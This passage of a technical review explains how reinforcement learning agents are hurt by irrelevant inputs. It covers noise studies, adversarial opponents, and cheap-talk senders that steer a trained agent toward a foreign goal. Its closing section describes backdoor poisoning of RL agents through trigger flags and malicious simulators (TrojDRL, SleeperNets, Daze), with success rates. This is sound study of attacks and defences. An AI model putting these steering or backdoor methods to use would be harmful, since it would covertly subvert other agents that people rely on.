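Grooten and colleagues went much further in 2023 with their "extremely noisy environments", in which 80% to 99% of the inputs are random numbers. They trained SAC and TD3 for 1 million steps on four simulated bodies, with five seeds per setting. On Humanoid, the most complex body, which normally has 376 inputs, SAC scored about 4,500 without noise. When 90% of the inputs were noise, neither algorithm learned a decent policy for Humanoid, and TD3 ended at 817. On HalfCheetah, also with 90% noise, TD3 still scored 9,453, which is 85% of its score with the noise filter that Grooten and colleagues propose. At 98% noise, ordinary SAC and TD3 also failed on HalfCheetah and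 the other two bodies.

At the 90% setting, Humanoid and HalfCheetah both had nine noise inputs per useful one, so the ratio can't explain why one agent learned and the other did not. The absolute number might, since Humanoid had 3,384 noise inputs and HalfCheetah only 153, but another experiment makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) tested TD3 and several agents with additional prediction objectives on similar bodies, with 16 to 256 noise inputs, 12 seeds and 1.5 million steps. On Ant, a four-legged body with 111 inputs, every method did much worse once there were 128 noise inputs, which is fewer than HalfCheetah had and barely more than one per useful input. The two studies used different networks, but the contrast suggests that the difficulty of the task matters a lot.

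In the same experiments, agents that also had to predict their next observation, including the noise, did better than TD3. This is surprising because random numbers can't be predicted, so the extra objective should have made learning harder. Predicting the useful inputs may have given the network a much richer training signal than reward alone.

The size and distribution of the noise also affect the return. Grooten and colleagues increased the standard deviation of the noise on HalfCheetah from 1 to 16 while keeping the noise at 90% of the inputs, and SAC's return fell steeply. This would be expected if the network still had some weight on each noise input, because the same weight would then move the output up to 16 times as far. In another test, they drew the noise from the distributions of the real inputs instead of a standard normal distribution, and TD3's return also dropped considerably.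 Many of the real distributions look nothing like a normal distribution centred on zero. One possible reason this hurts is that the weight on a useless input fades more slowly when the input's average isn't zero, as in the regression example in the previous section.

### When extra inputs do little harm, or help

Some agents perform well despite useless inputs. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) added normally distributed dummy variables to four Control Suite tasks and trained two other algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. Both algorithms still reached the best performance on cartpole_swingup, walker_walk and a task with a four-legged body, though the dummy variables slowed learning slightly on walker_walk.

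Training time probably explains part of the difference from the 2026 results. The learning curves for this walker experiment show only 4,000 of the episodes, while Liu and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps, or about 300 episodes of the usual 1,000 steps. The dummy variables were also independent noise with an average of zero, which is the easiest kind to average out. An agent with enough data can learn to ignore such inputs. In that case, a short experiment makes a delay in learning look like a permanent loss.

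PPO did much worse in *Adversarial Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where it mostly failed to make reasonable progress on six Control Suite tasks after the researchers padded each observation to 32 numbers with noise. But they generated the noise from the original state values, so the padding may have contained noisy copies of useful inputs. This makes the result weaker evidence about truly irrelevant inputs.

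A larger observation isn't harmful in itself. In *Can Increasing Input Dimensionality Improve Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Ota, Oiki and colleagues (2020) added 240 numbers to the observation and got higher returns. The extra numbers came from a separate network that learned to predict the next observation. The agent could have computed the same information from the original inputs, but the added numbers made it easier to use. Over five seeds, SAC's best average return rose from 6,093 to 9,561 on Humanoid and from 3,402 to 5,237 on Walker2d. On Hopper, it rose only from 3,317 to 3,512, and TD3 did slightly worse with the added numbers.

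Ota and colleagues then tested on Ant whether the larger input explained the improvement. When they trained the extra network only on reward, without the prediction task, returns were much lower. Giving ordinary SAC larger hidden layers, so that it had as many weights as the full system, helped somewhat, but less than the full system did. The benefit therefore depended on what the added inputs contained.

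### What a low score cannot separate

An agent may score below the oracle because it learns more slowly, because its policy depends on the distractors, or both. These problems need different solutions, and the return alone doesn't distinguish them.

In the toy task from the first section, two agents can earn the same test score for different reasons. The first goes right with probability σ(4x + d), having trained only on values of d between −0.1 and 0.1. The second has learned to ignore d but has trained too little on x, and goes right with probability σ(1.1x). If a researcher tests both with d drawn uniformly between −8 and 8, each earns an average return of about 0.75. With the values of d from training, the first earns 0.98 and the second still earns 0.75. The first has therefore learned the task and needs to lose its weight on d, while the second needs more training on the task.

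Senapati and Hanna's results for SAC and TD3 have this ambiguity because the test distractors had new centres and formulas. They describe the new distractors as in-distribution, which is true in the sense that the same random procedure generates the training and test distractors. But each agent trains with only one draw from that procedure, so a test value can be new to the agent even if the procedure often produces it.

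The PPO scores come from the training episodes, so the PPO gap can't include the effect of new centres or formulas. Comparing the three gaps to decide which algorithm resists distractors better would therefore be misleading.

Grooten and colleagues ran 10 separate test episodes after every 5,000 training steps, with noise drawn from the same distribution as in training. Over a million steps, each noise input covers practically its whole range, so unfamiliar values of individual inputs can't explain the failure on Humanoid. Liu and colleagues also used separate evaluation episodes and don't report changing the distractors for them, so the near-zero scores on reacher_hard probably reflect a failure to learn as well.

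Senapati and Hanna provide more direct evidence of a learning problem in a much smaller environment, with one useful input, 20 distractors and two actions. There they could calculate the true value of each action and compare it with a trained network's estimate. Over 20 seeds, an ordinary network's estimates were significantly less accurate in most of the 20 states than those of a network with a learned input mask. The distractors had the same statistics in the test as in training, so the errors show that they had damaged what the network learned about the task.

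Familiar distractor values can also lower the return of an agent that has learned the task. If the policy still has small weights on hundreds of noise inputs, their combined fluctuations disturb its actions at every step. A related result suggests that this matters less than the disruption of learning. Glossop and colleagues found in 2022 that even a little observation noise during training does far more damage than the same noise added only at evaluation, according to *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In the 2026 paper's own experiments, mild noise during training strongly impaired SAC on two difficult tasks. But this noise corrupts the useful inputs, so the agent loses information it needs. Noise in separate inputs might have different effects.

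Song and colleagues changed only the irrelevant part of the observation between training and testing, which comes closer to separating the causes. Applying this design to Senapati and Hanna's agents would mean scoring each trained policy twice, once with its training distractors and once with new ones. The difference between the two scores would measure the harm from unfamiliar values. Any gap between the oracle's score and the score with the training distractors would come from poorer learning and from reactions to familiar noise.

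## How can an agent that scored well in training be thrown off by an input that never mattered?

Even an agent that has learned its task can fail when an irrelevant input takes a value that it didn't take in training. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, one of which is always correct, and an irrelevant input u has a small effect on the choice. The logit margin, which is the score of the correct action minus the score of the other, is

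1 + 0.3u

so the policy picks the correct action with probability σ(1 + 0.3u). If u stays between −1 and 1 during training, this probability stays between 0.67 and 0.79, and the policy always prefers the correct action. If u later falls to −5, the margin becomes −0.5, the probability drops to 0.38, and the policy prefers the wrong action.

The agent's preference flips at u ≈ −3.3. If it always takes its preferred action during evaluation, its score does not drop as u approaches that point. The agent makes no mistakes at u = −3 but chooses wrongly every time at u = −4.

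Some unfamiliar values do no harm. At u = 5, for example, the probability of the correct action rises to 0.92. The margin can also differ between situations. Where it is 0.4 + 0.3u, the preference already flips at u ≈ −1.3, so the same value of u can reverse some decisions but not others.

In a network with hidden layers, the policy can be completely independent of u in training and still fail outside the training range. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the margin is

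1 − 0.8 × max(0, −u − 2)

When u is between −1 and 1, the unit outputs zero and the margin is 1. The gradient for the unit's weights is also zero, so training on this range never corrects them. At u = −5, the unit outputs 3, the margin falls to −1.4, and the probability of the correct action is 0.20.

### A robot that stops when a human stands in a corner

*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) reports a failure of this kind in a simulated robot that has to carry two boxes to a cart. A simulated human is on the same map, but neither can cross the road that separates them. The robot observes the exact positions of itself, the human, the boxes and the cart, and how many boxes it and the human are each holding. The human can therefore affect the robot only through these observations.

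The robot earns 1 for picking up each of the two boxes and 2 for placing it on the cart, so it can earn at most 6. It loses 0.005 at every step, and the episode ends when both boxes are on the cart or after 500 steps. Lim and Soh trained five robots with PPO, each for 800,000 steps, alongside a human who chose actions at random. They then trained three adversaries against each finished robot. Each adversary was a human whose reward was the negative of the robot's.

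The human's position is still irrelevant even if an adversary moves in response to the robot. Under the optimality proof in the first section, an irrelevant input may depend on the task state. A robot that ignored the human would earn just as much reward with an adversary as with a random human.

Lim and Soh ran each pairing 30 times. With the random human, all five robots earned close to the maximum in every run. With an adversary, the mean return fell by as much as 126%. A fall can exceed 100% because the time penalty can make the return negative. For example, a robot that normally earns 5.5 might pick up one box and then stand still until the episode ends. It would earn 1 but lose 2.5 in penalties, so its return would be −1.5, which is 7 lower than normal, or a fall of 127%.

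The robots usually failed by standing still. When the human loitered in a small area near the edge of the map, the robot stopped moving. In one episode, it stopped on its way to the second box and stayed there until the end. The failure probably lasts because neither of them moves. The robot then receives almost the same observation at every step, so its action probabilities hardly change.

Not every adversary worked. Lim and Soh report that each robot had large losses against at least one of its own adversaries. However, they trained five robots but refer to "all three robots", so it is unclear how many were vulnerable.

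Some adversaries also lowered the returns of robots they had not been trained against. The third robot's return fell by 6.05 when it faced an adversary trained against the fourth. That same adversary reduced the second robot's return more than one of the adversaries trained against the second robot did. An attacker might therefore not need access to the target. The attacks may transfer because all five robots had trained with the same kind of random human, so they had the same gaps in their experience. The size of the effect varied from robot to robot, as one would expect if each network had filled those gaps differently.

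### Why a human who roamed more widely helped

Lim and Soh then added up the absolute values of each input's weights in the first layer of a robot's policy network. The totals for the human's position did not converge to zero during training, so the network had not learned to discard those inputs at that layer. They point out that later layers could still cancel the effect of these inputs, but that this is harder to learn.

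Lim and Soh suspected that the adversaries succeeded by standing where the random human had rarely been. A human who picks a random action at every step doesn't get far, because moves in opposite directions cancel out. Four of the six available actions are moves, so on an open map this human would typically be about 18 steps from its starting point after 500 steps. Lim and Soh therefore tried a "natural walk", in which the human keeps going in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before choosing another. By the same calculation, this human would typically end up about 74 steps away. Their map of visited positions shows that the natural walk covered much more of the accessible area than the random one.

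They trained five new robots with this human, and the attacks no longer had a clear effect. Across all 75 robot-adversary pairings, the mean return stayed between 5.27 and 5.60, compared with 5.56 to 5.59 with the original random human. The weights on the human's position still did not go to zero.

This is good evidence that coverage matters, because the task, algorithm and observations were the same in both cases and the main change was where the human went during training. The result also shows that nonzero input weights are not enough to make a policy fail.

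The experiment doesn't show what the new robots had learned. Later layers may have cancelled the human's position so that the policy no longer depended on it, or the policy may still have depended on it but kept margins large enough to stay correct. In the first example, a margin of 4 + 0.3u still gives the correct action a probability of 0.92 at u = −5. Lim and Soh lean towards the second kind of explanation. They hypothesize that the robot has learned to respond correctly because it has seen the human almost everywhere, and they leave open whether the original failure comes from neural-network policies in general or from PPO.

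Wider coverage helps in either case because it exposes mistakes while the agent can still learn from them. The reward's pull on a small irrelevant weight is proportional to the average of the input's square, by the formula in the second section. If u ranges from −5 to 5 instead of −1 to 1, that average is 25 times as large. Hidden units that were inactive over the narrower range may also become active and start to receive gradients.

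Lim and Soh don't say clearly whether they trained new adversaries against the new robots or reused the old ones. If they reused the old ones, the test shows only that the old attacks stopped working. Lim and Soh note that covering the whole observation space may be impossible in a more complex task, which limits deliberate randomisation as a remedy.

### Opponents that win by manipulating what the victim sees

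Lim and Soh's experiment builds on *Adversarial Policies*, in which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked agents in two-player games between simulated robots. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. The victims were strong players that other researchers had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for only 20 million steps.

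The best-known adversarial blocker in the game You Shall Not Pass falls to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up. The runner then usually falls over too, without any contact. This blocker won 86% of games, whereas a normal one won 47%.

To check that the adversary won through the runner's observations, Gleave and colleagues masked the opponent's position in the runner's input, replacing it with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. They left everything else unchanged, including the adversary's policy. The table shows how often the blocker won.

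| Blocker | Normal runner | Masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Masking made the runner much worse against a normal opponent but almost unbeatable against the adversary. The bottom row is strong evidence that the adversary had won by changing what the runner saw, since it could still have physically got in the masked runner's way. Gleave and colleagues report the same trend in their other games, though it is less clear there.

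The top row shows that an opponent's position isn't strictly irrelevant in these games. A normal blocker can knock the runner over, so the runner benefits from seeing where it is. This information was useless against the fallen adversary, but the runner had learned to react to it. Lim and Soh's road avoids this complication because the human there can never touch the robot or the boxes.

Unfamiliar observations alone were usually not enough to beat the victims. Gleave and colleagues also tried opponents that moved at random and opponents that applied no force. These won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in a sumo wrestling game. In a penalty shootout, they won 30% to 50%, though this may be partly because kickers sometimes miss regardless of what the opponent does.

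Activity in the victims' hidden units supports the same conclusion. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to this activity during play against a normal opponent, then measured how unusual it was against other opponents. Random opponents produced activity nearly as unusual as the adversaries did, yet rarely won. So an unusual internal state didn't reliably predict a loss. The adversary had to find the particular unfamiliar observations that led to bad actions.

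An attacker may find a harmful combination of inputs more easily when it controls more of them. Suppose ten irrelevant inputs each have a weight of 0.3 and vary independently between −1 and 1, so the margin is 1 plus 0.3 times their sum. In training, these inputs typically move the margin by about 0.55. An attacker that sets all ten to −1 lowers the margin by 3 and reduces the probability of the correct action to 0.12, even though every input stays within its training range. With k inputs, the largest possible movement grows in proportion to k, while the typical movement grows only with the square root of k.

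Gleave and colleagues found that adversaries did much worse in sumo between four-legged bodies, where they controlled 15 numbers in the victim's observation, than between humanoids, where they controlled 24. But the bodies also differ in other ways, and a four-legged body may be harder to topple. Lim and Soh's results show that an attack doesn't need many inputs, because the human's position in their experiments is only two numbers.

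Gleave and colleagues also trained the runner further against its adversary. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but new adversaries trained against the improved runners won at least as often as the first had. The new ones lay on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the original had won without touching it. The extra training may therefore have protected the runner against misleading observations while leaving it open to physical interference. Lim and Soh's human couldn't switch tactics in this way, so training new adversaries against their improved robots would give a clearer test of that protection.

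There seems to be no direct replication of Lim and Soh's experiment. In the closest follow-up, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) added neutral agents to games and driving simulations. These agents belong to neither side and take no direct part in the victims' task. The victims' win rate fell from 95% to 8% in one battle in the strategy game StarCraft II, with eight soldiers on each side, and from 100% to 12% on a simulated highway.

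Unlike Lim and Soh's adversaries, the neutral agents didn't need to know the victims' rewards. Peng and colleagues rewarded them for damaging or delaying the victims and trained a separate network to estimate that reward from what the neutral agents could see. But a neutral car can also affect the task directly by blocking a lane, so the win rates don't show how much harm came from observations alone.

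All these attacks began after the victim had finished training. An attacker that can send the victim useless messages throughout training has other options, which the next section covers.

### When a familiar input stops matching the task

An agent can also fail when every value of an input is familiar but its relation to the task has changed. In the earlier toy task, the agent should go right when x is +1 and left when x is −1. Suppose that an irrelevant input d equals x throughout training. If the margin for going right is x + 3d, the agent chooses correctly with probability 0.98. If d later becomes an independent coin flip, that probability falls to 0.12 whenever d and x disagree, and the average is 0.55. Training included both values of d many times but never a case where d and x disagreed, which is why coverage has to include combinations of irrelevant inputs with the task state.

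Song and colleagues call this kind of failure observational overfitting. Their agent relied on the clouds and scores in its *Sonic* training levels, but a new level can show the same clouds and scores with different obstacles.

To study this in a controlled setting, Song and colleagues extended their experiment with two transformed copies of the state to standard simulated tasks. One copy had 30 numbers and stayed the same in every level, while the other had 100 and changed from level to level. After training on 10 levels, agents improved substantially on new levels in some tasks, such as balancing a pole, but not in others. Wider and deeper networks often did better on new levels, but the best choice depended on the task and the activation function.

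In a separate test, Song and colleagues turned the changing copy into images and removed the useful copy, so an agent could succeed only by memorising the transformation used in each training level. A small image network called NatureCNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50. A network called IMPALA could memorise 2 but not 5, and a larger version couldn't memorise even 2. The larger networks had more weights, so they didn't fail for lack of capacity. Song and colleagues suggest that the larger networks' design makes gradient descent favour solutions that carry over to new levels.

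They also trained many kinds of image network on 100 levels of *CoinRun*, a platform game. All reached a training score of 9 or 10, but their scores on new levels ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. This is weaker evidence about irrelevant inputs, because new levels also change the layout the agent must navigate.

The video game Pong provides a more direct example. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good clue to the ball's height. According to *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent that easily beat this opponent could no longer return the ball when the researchers hid the opponent, even though the ball was still visible.

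In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) edit the game's memory so that the opponent's paddle stays visible but doesn't move while the ball travels towards the agent. The paddle remains at a familiar height, but its height no longer tracks the ball, and the agent's performance drops. As in Gleave and colleagues' games, the opponent's position isn't completely irrelevant, since the agent can use it to aim, but the agent doesn't need it to return the ball.

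This is one of more than 224 game variations that Blüml and colleagues created. They tested several kinds of agent on about 30 of them, and every kind scored significantly lower than on the original games. Human players largely maintained their scores in many of these variations. But some variations remove enemies or stop traffic, so the overall drop measures how poorly the agents adapt to changes in general, not just to irrelevant inputs.

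Earlier work suggests that the opponent's behaviour in training affects how much an agent uses the opponent's paddle as a clue to where the ball is. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compared Pong agents trained against two computer opponents. One always followed the ball, while the other followed it only when it was approaching and otherwise moved at random. Agents trained against the first opponent learned a better policy for beating it, but seemed to generalise poorly. The researchers inferred that these agents were using the paddle to locate the ball, and judged them unsuitable for playing against people.

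The largest drop comes from a 2025 demonstration by da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that combine reinforcement learning with causal reasoning. The task is CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Its four core inputs are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The researchers added eight spurious inputs, which encoded the best action during training but were noise in the test. They trained one PPO agent on all 12 inputs and another on only the core four, and repeated this with longer and heavier poles.

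| Pole | All 12 inputs, training conditions | All 12 inputs, noise | Core inputs only, training conditions | Core inputs only, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Long | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Heavy | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

The agent with all 12 inputs lost 95% to 97% of its return. In standard CartPole, random actions keep the pole up for about 20 steps, so a return of 15 suggests that the agent had learned almost nothing it could use when it had only the core inputs.

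The spurious inputs meet the definition of irrelevance because they affect neither the reward nor the movement of the cart and pole, and the four core inputs are enough to balance the pole. But the spurious inputs are an extreme case because they gave the agent the answer throughout training. With the heavy pole, the agent that received them even scored higher in training conditions. The result therefore shows how badly an agent can fail when a reliable shortcut disappears, but it doesn't estimate the harm from ordinary noise.

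The agent with only core inputs doesn't solve the general problem either, because da Costa Cunha and colleagues chose the four useful inputs in advance. They call its algorithm CausalPPO, but the agent is what earlier sections call an oracle agent. Its scores stayed the same because the changed inputs never reached its network.

*Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026) shows that irrelevant objects can also disrupt physical robots. The robots learned by behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy demonstrations without rewards. As the researchers added distractor objects, the success rate of ordinary behaviour cloning fell from 75% to 30%. With three distractors present, moving one changed the policy's action about 13% to 20% as much as moving an object that mattered to the task.

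## Can someone control an agent through a useless input that was present during training?

The adversaries in the previous section attacked agents that were already trained. Someone who controls a useless input from the first step of training can also influence what the agent learns. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in small simulated tasks. By adding a few numbers to the observation, they slowed an agent's learning, sped it up, or steered the trained agent towards a goal that wasn't its own.

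Cheap talk is a term from game theory for messages that cost nothing to send and don't directly change anyone's payoff. In this setting, a sender reads the state s at each step and computes a message m = f(s). The victim, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, observes both and chooses action a with probability π(a | s, f(s)). For any two messages m and m′,

P(s′ | s, m, a) = P(s′ | s, m′, a)

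R(s, m, a) = R(s, m′, a)

The message therefore affects neither the dynamics nor the reward. The sender computes it from the task state s, so it is correlated with s, but it contains no new information for the victim, who also sees s.

Lu and colleagues wanted the weakest attacker that could still have an effect. Their sender can't hide any of the state, because it only appends numbers to the observation. It can't change the rewards or the dynamics, and it never sees the victim's actions or weights. The function f is deterministic and fixed for a whole training run, so the sender can't add randomness or adjust its messages as the victim improves. Real inputs that might work this way include billboards beside a road where self-driving cars collect data, tags on content that trains a recommender system, and financial market orders priced too far from the current price to trade.

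### Why a table is safe during training

Suppose the victim keeps a table with a separate entry for every pair of state and message. Proposition 1 in the paper shows that no sender can affect this victim's training, as long as each state's starting entries are the same for every message.

The proof compares two identical victims, one with sender f and one with sender g. The first observes only pairs (s, f(s)), and the second observes only pairs (s, g(s)). By assumption, both initially act the same way in every state. If they still do after some number of updates, they encounter the same states, actions and rewards with the same probabilities, because neither rewards nor dynamics depend on the message. The learning rule then changes the first victim's entry for (s, f(s)) exactly as it changes the second victim's entry for (s, g(s)), so they still act alike after the next update. By induction,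 they act alike throughout training.

The useless variable in Rajan and colleagues' example slowed a table learner by giving it more entries to fill. A cheap talk sender can't cause this delay. Its message is a fixed function of the state, so the victim still has only one entry per state to learn.

But Proposition 1 doesn't cover messages that the victim never saw in training. If the sender switches to such messages after training, the victim looks up entries that still hold its starting policy, which often picks actions at random. The sender can then choose, in each state, whether the victim acts as trained or untrained. That is enough to ruin the return, but it gives the sender very little control over what the victim does instead.

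Proposition 2 covers any learner, with or without a table, that is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy in every Markov decision process (a task with states, actions, rewards and fixed transition probabilities). A state and its message together form the state of another Markov decision process, so the guarantee still applies. By the Bellman argument in the first section, adding an irrelevant input doesn't change the best possible return, so the learner achieves the best possible return in the original task.

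This guarantee covers only the final result of learning. Lu and colleagues point out that a sender may still slow learning considerably, and deep reinforcement learning algorithms generally have no such guarantee. The result also doesn't protect against new messages. The victim's return in training depends only on the state-message pairs that occur, so an optimal policy can do anything when it meets other pairs.

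### Training a sender on whole training runs

The sender is a neural network, which Lu and colleagues train with evolution strategies. In each generation, they make many copies of the sender and add a little random noise to each copy's weights. Each copy sends messages to new victims as they train from scratch with PPO. A copy's score is its victims' average reward over the whole training run, with the sign reversed if the aim is to do harm. The sender's weights then move towards those of the copies that scored well.

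If φ stands for the weights, ε for the random noise and σ for its size, the direction of the move is the average of

score(φ + σε) × ε/σ

over all the copies. This needs only the final scores, so nobody has to calculate how a small change in the messages would carry through thousands of updates to the victim.

The approach comes from opponent shaping, the study of agents that influence how other agents learn. An older method, LOLA, builds the opponent's learning rule into the agent's own updates. According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), LOLA requires access to that rule and accounts only for the immediate effect on the opponent's updates. Scoring whole training runs avoids both limits.

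### Harmful and helpful messages

Lu and colleagues used four tasks. Cartpole and Reacher are versions of the pole-balancing and arm-reaching tasks in earlier sections. In Pendulum, the victim swings up a weighted rod and holds it upright. The fourth task is the Minatar version of Breakout, a simplified copy of the Atari game. The sender's message added two numbers to the four that the victim observes in Cartpole, two to the three in Pendulum, four to the ten in Reacher, and 32 to the 400 in Breakout.

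The experiment compared a harmful and a helpful sender with two controls, one that sent only zeros and one whose network kept its random starting weights. Victims of the harmful sender did far worse in training than victims in the control groups, while victims of the helpful sender learned faster. Each learning curve averages 10 victims that faced the same trained sender, so the results show that a given sender works on new victims, but not how reliably the search finds an effective sender.

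In Cartpole, a longer message did little extra harm. In Pendulum, even the random sender's messages improved learning. To check whether this was a side effect of a larger network, the researchers removed the channel altogether. Victims without the channel did about as well as those that received zeros, so a random function of the state can apparently be a useful feature.

They also compared the helpful sender in Cartpole with one that passed on the action scores of an already trained policy. The helpful sender did better, even though the other sender practically told the victim which action to take. This fits Ota and colleagues' finding that extra inputs computed from the original ones can raise an agent's return.

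Proposition 1 implies that the harm must come from weights that different states share. Lu and colleagues suspected catastrophic interference, in which learning about one situation undoes what the network has learned about another. To test this, they sorted experience from partly trained Cartpole victims into ten groups by time step within the episode, then calculated the update that each group alone would produce. Updates from early steps worked against updates from late ones with the harmful sender, whereas the updates tended to point the same way with the helpful sender.

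A small example shows how a message can have either effect. Suppose a model computes a score for going right in two states. Each state has its own weight, w1 or w2, as in a table, so an update in one state doesn't change the score in the other. The sender then sends the message 1 in both states, and the model multiplies it by a shared weight v. The scores become w1 + v and w2 + v. With the weights in the order (w1, w2, v), an update that raises the score changes them in the direction (1, 0, 1) in the first state and (0, 1, 1) in the second.

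If right is the correct action in both states, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is 0.5, so learning in one state helps in the other. If left is correct in the second state, its update changes sign and the cosine is −0.5, so each update partly undoes the other. A sender can therefore help the agent learn by sending similar messages in states that need the same action, or hinder it by doing so in states that need opposite actions.

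The measurements show that conflicting updates accompany slow learning in Cartpole, but not how much of the harm comes from this conflict or whether the same happens in the other three tasks.

### Why an adversary that adapted did worse

Lu and colleagues also tried a sender that learned at the same time as the victim. They used robust adversarial reinforcement learning, a 2017 method that trains an agent and an adversary against each other. Although this sender could change its messages during the run, choose them at random and train directly against the victim's current policy, it did less harm in Cartpole, because the victim eventually learned to ignore the channel.

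Lu and colleagues attribute this to the adaptive sender learning to send whatever lowers the return now, without accounting for how the victim's policy will develop. But when a message causes mistakes, the resulting gradient reduces the victim's dependence on it. The fixed sender's score covers the whole run, so the search favours messages that keep disrupting the victim's learning.

The adaptive sender's changing messages may also have helped the victim, because it saw many different messages in similar states. This widens coverage, as Lim and Soh's more widely roaming human did.

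### Steering the victim after training

A second set of experiments tested whether the sender could make the trained victim pursue a different goal. The new goal was to keep the cart at a randomly chosen point in Cartpole, to hold the rod at a randomly chosen angle in Pendulum, and to reach for a yellow circle instead of the victim's own blue one in Reacher.

This attack uses two message functions. One sends messages while the victim trains on its normal task. The other sends messages after training and takes both the state and the sender's goal as input. Lu and colleagues optimised the two together, scoring each pair by how well the victim achieved the sender's goal after training. They allowed the second function only one attempt on each new victim, with no earlier trials on that victim and no access to its weights.

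The victims pursued the sender's goals almost as well as an agent trained directly for those goals with PPO. To test how much the training messages contributed, the researchers trained other victims with random messages, then let a new sender practise on each finished victim. In Reacher, this new sender couldn't reach the best possible score, so the learned messages had evidently made the first victims easier to steer.

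In Pendulum, Lu and colleagues trained 10 victims with the learned messages and 10 with random ones, then varied the message while holding the state fixed. After training with the learned messages, the message could move the victim's action over a much wider range, and it had nearly the same effect in all 10 victims. Their actions therefore depended on the message in the sense of the first section, and because the effect was so consistent, a sender can control a victim it has never met.

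Suppose every victim applies a turning force of g(s) + 2m, where m is the message and g(s) is the force it would apply in state s if the message were zero. To get a force of 1 when g(s) is −0.4, the sender would send 0.7. If the weight on m were 2 in one victim and −1 in another, the same message would change their turning forces in opposite directions.

The paper says the training messages create spurious correlations in the victim's policy. The sender could do this by sending a message that correlates with the force a good policy would apply. The victim would then learn to rely on both the state and the message, as the CartPole agent in the previous section did with inputs that encoded the best action. After training, the sender could send the message value associated with whatever force it wanted the victim to apply.

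### How realistic is the attack?

The sender doesn't need access to the real victim, but it needs many simulated ones. In Cartpole, Lu and colleagues trained about 8.4 million victims from scratch. This took only two hours on four graphics processors, because the task is tiny and they ran thousands of victims in parallel. The longest experiment, steering in Reacher, took 20 hours on the same hardware.

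Larger tasks would take much more computation. The settings for Breakout list 256 generations with 128 copies of the sender in each, or about 33,000 victims at one per copy. If each victim took a day to train on one machine, training them all would take about 90 machine-years.

The attacker also needs a good simulation of the task and of the victim's learning process. The victims in the tests started from new random weights, but they used the same algorithm and settings as the simulated victims the sender had trained on. An attacker who wrongly guessed the network size or learning rate might have much less influence.

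Another obstacle is that the sender must see the state. A billboard, for example, would have to change its display according to the position and speed of the car in front of it. Lu and colleagues note that a sender that can't see the state can send only one constant message.

On the other hand, the attacker doesn't need a specially built channel. Vischer and colleagues found in 2021 that an agent needs only two of Cartpole's four inputs to learn the best policy. Lu and colleagues' sender did about as much harm by adding numbers to the unneeded inputs as by appending messages. They acknowledge that most popular attacks in machine learning research are impractical, and present a fixed sender partly to study how reinforcement learning fails. The evidence is strong for that purpose because the sender's limits rule out most other explanations.

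The first defence they suggest is to use knowledge of the task to remove inputs that an outsider might control. Without such knowledge, these inputs are hard to find. The messages are functions of the state, so they contain information about the task, even though the victim doesn't need that information.

They also suggest checking for unfamiliar inputs after training, which could catch a sender that changes its messages to steer the victim. The check would have to consider the state and message together, since a familiar message can appear in a state where it never appeared before. It would not catch a sender that only disrupts training, because that sender's messages are part of the victim's normal data.

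### How backdoor poisoning differs

Steering a victim through planted messages resembles backdoor poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training so that the agent later takes a chosen action whenever it sees a trigger pattern. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) counts an attack as successful only if it also leaves the agent's normal performance intact, so that nobody notices. Attackers usually insert the trigger into some of the training observations and reward the agent for taking the chosen action there. An early example, *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), worked with changes to as little as 0.025% of the training data.

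A backdoor attacker changes the task to reward the agent for obeying the trigger. For their own attack, Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal at the triggers in the altered task if and only if it always takes the attacker's action there. A learner guaranteed to reach an optimal policy would therefore acquire the backdoor, even if it used a table instead of a neural network. A cheap talk sender leaves the task unchanged and exploits how a neural network learns, so it would not harm that tabular learner's training.

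Most of the newer work concerns backdoors, and much of it gives the attacker less control over rewards. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) keeps the altered rewards within the task's normal limits. The attack inserts the trigger into past observations and replaces actions that led to high returns with the attacker's chosen action. *UNIDOOR* (2025) still alters states, actions and rewards.

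*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Daze, an attack in which the attacker supplies the simulator where the victim trains but needs no access to rewards. In three simulated control tasks, the trigger was a flag at the end of the observation, which looks just like a cheap talk message. If the victim sees the flag and doesn't take the action the attacker wants, the simulator replaces the victim's choices with random actions for several steps. If the victim does take that action, the simulator removes the flag and lets it choose again. The flag therefore affects what the victim's actions do during training, and becomes irrelevant only when the victim leaves the malicious simulator.

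When the flag was inserted at a rate of 1%, victims later took an action close to the one the attacker chose in 92% to 99% of flagged states. Their normal returns stayed similar to those of unpoisoned agents, for example 1,628 against 1,736 on HalfCheetah. Rathbun and colleagues also triggered harmful behaviour in real robots, which they believe is a first for this kind of attack. But Daze makes the victim take one fixed action, whereas the cheap talk sender could choose a new goal each time.

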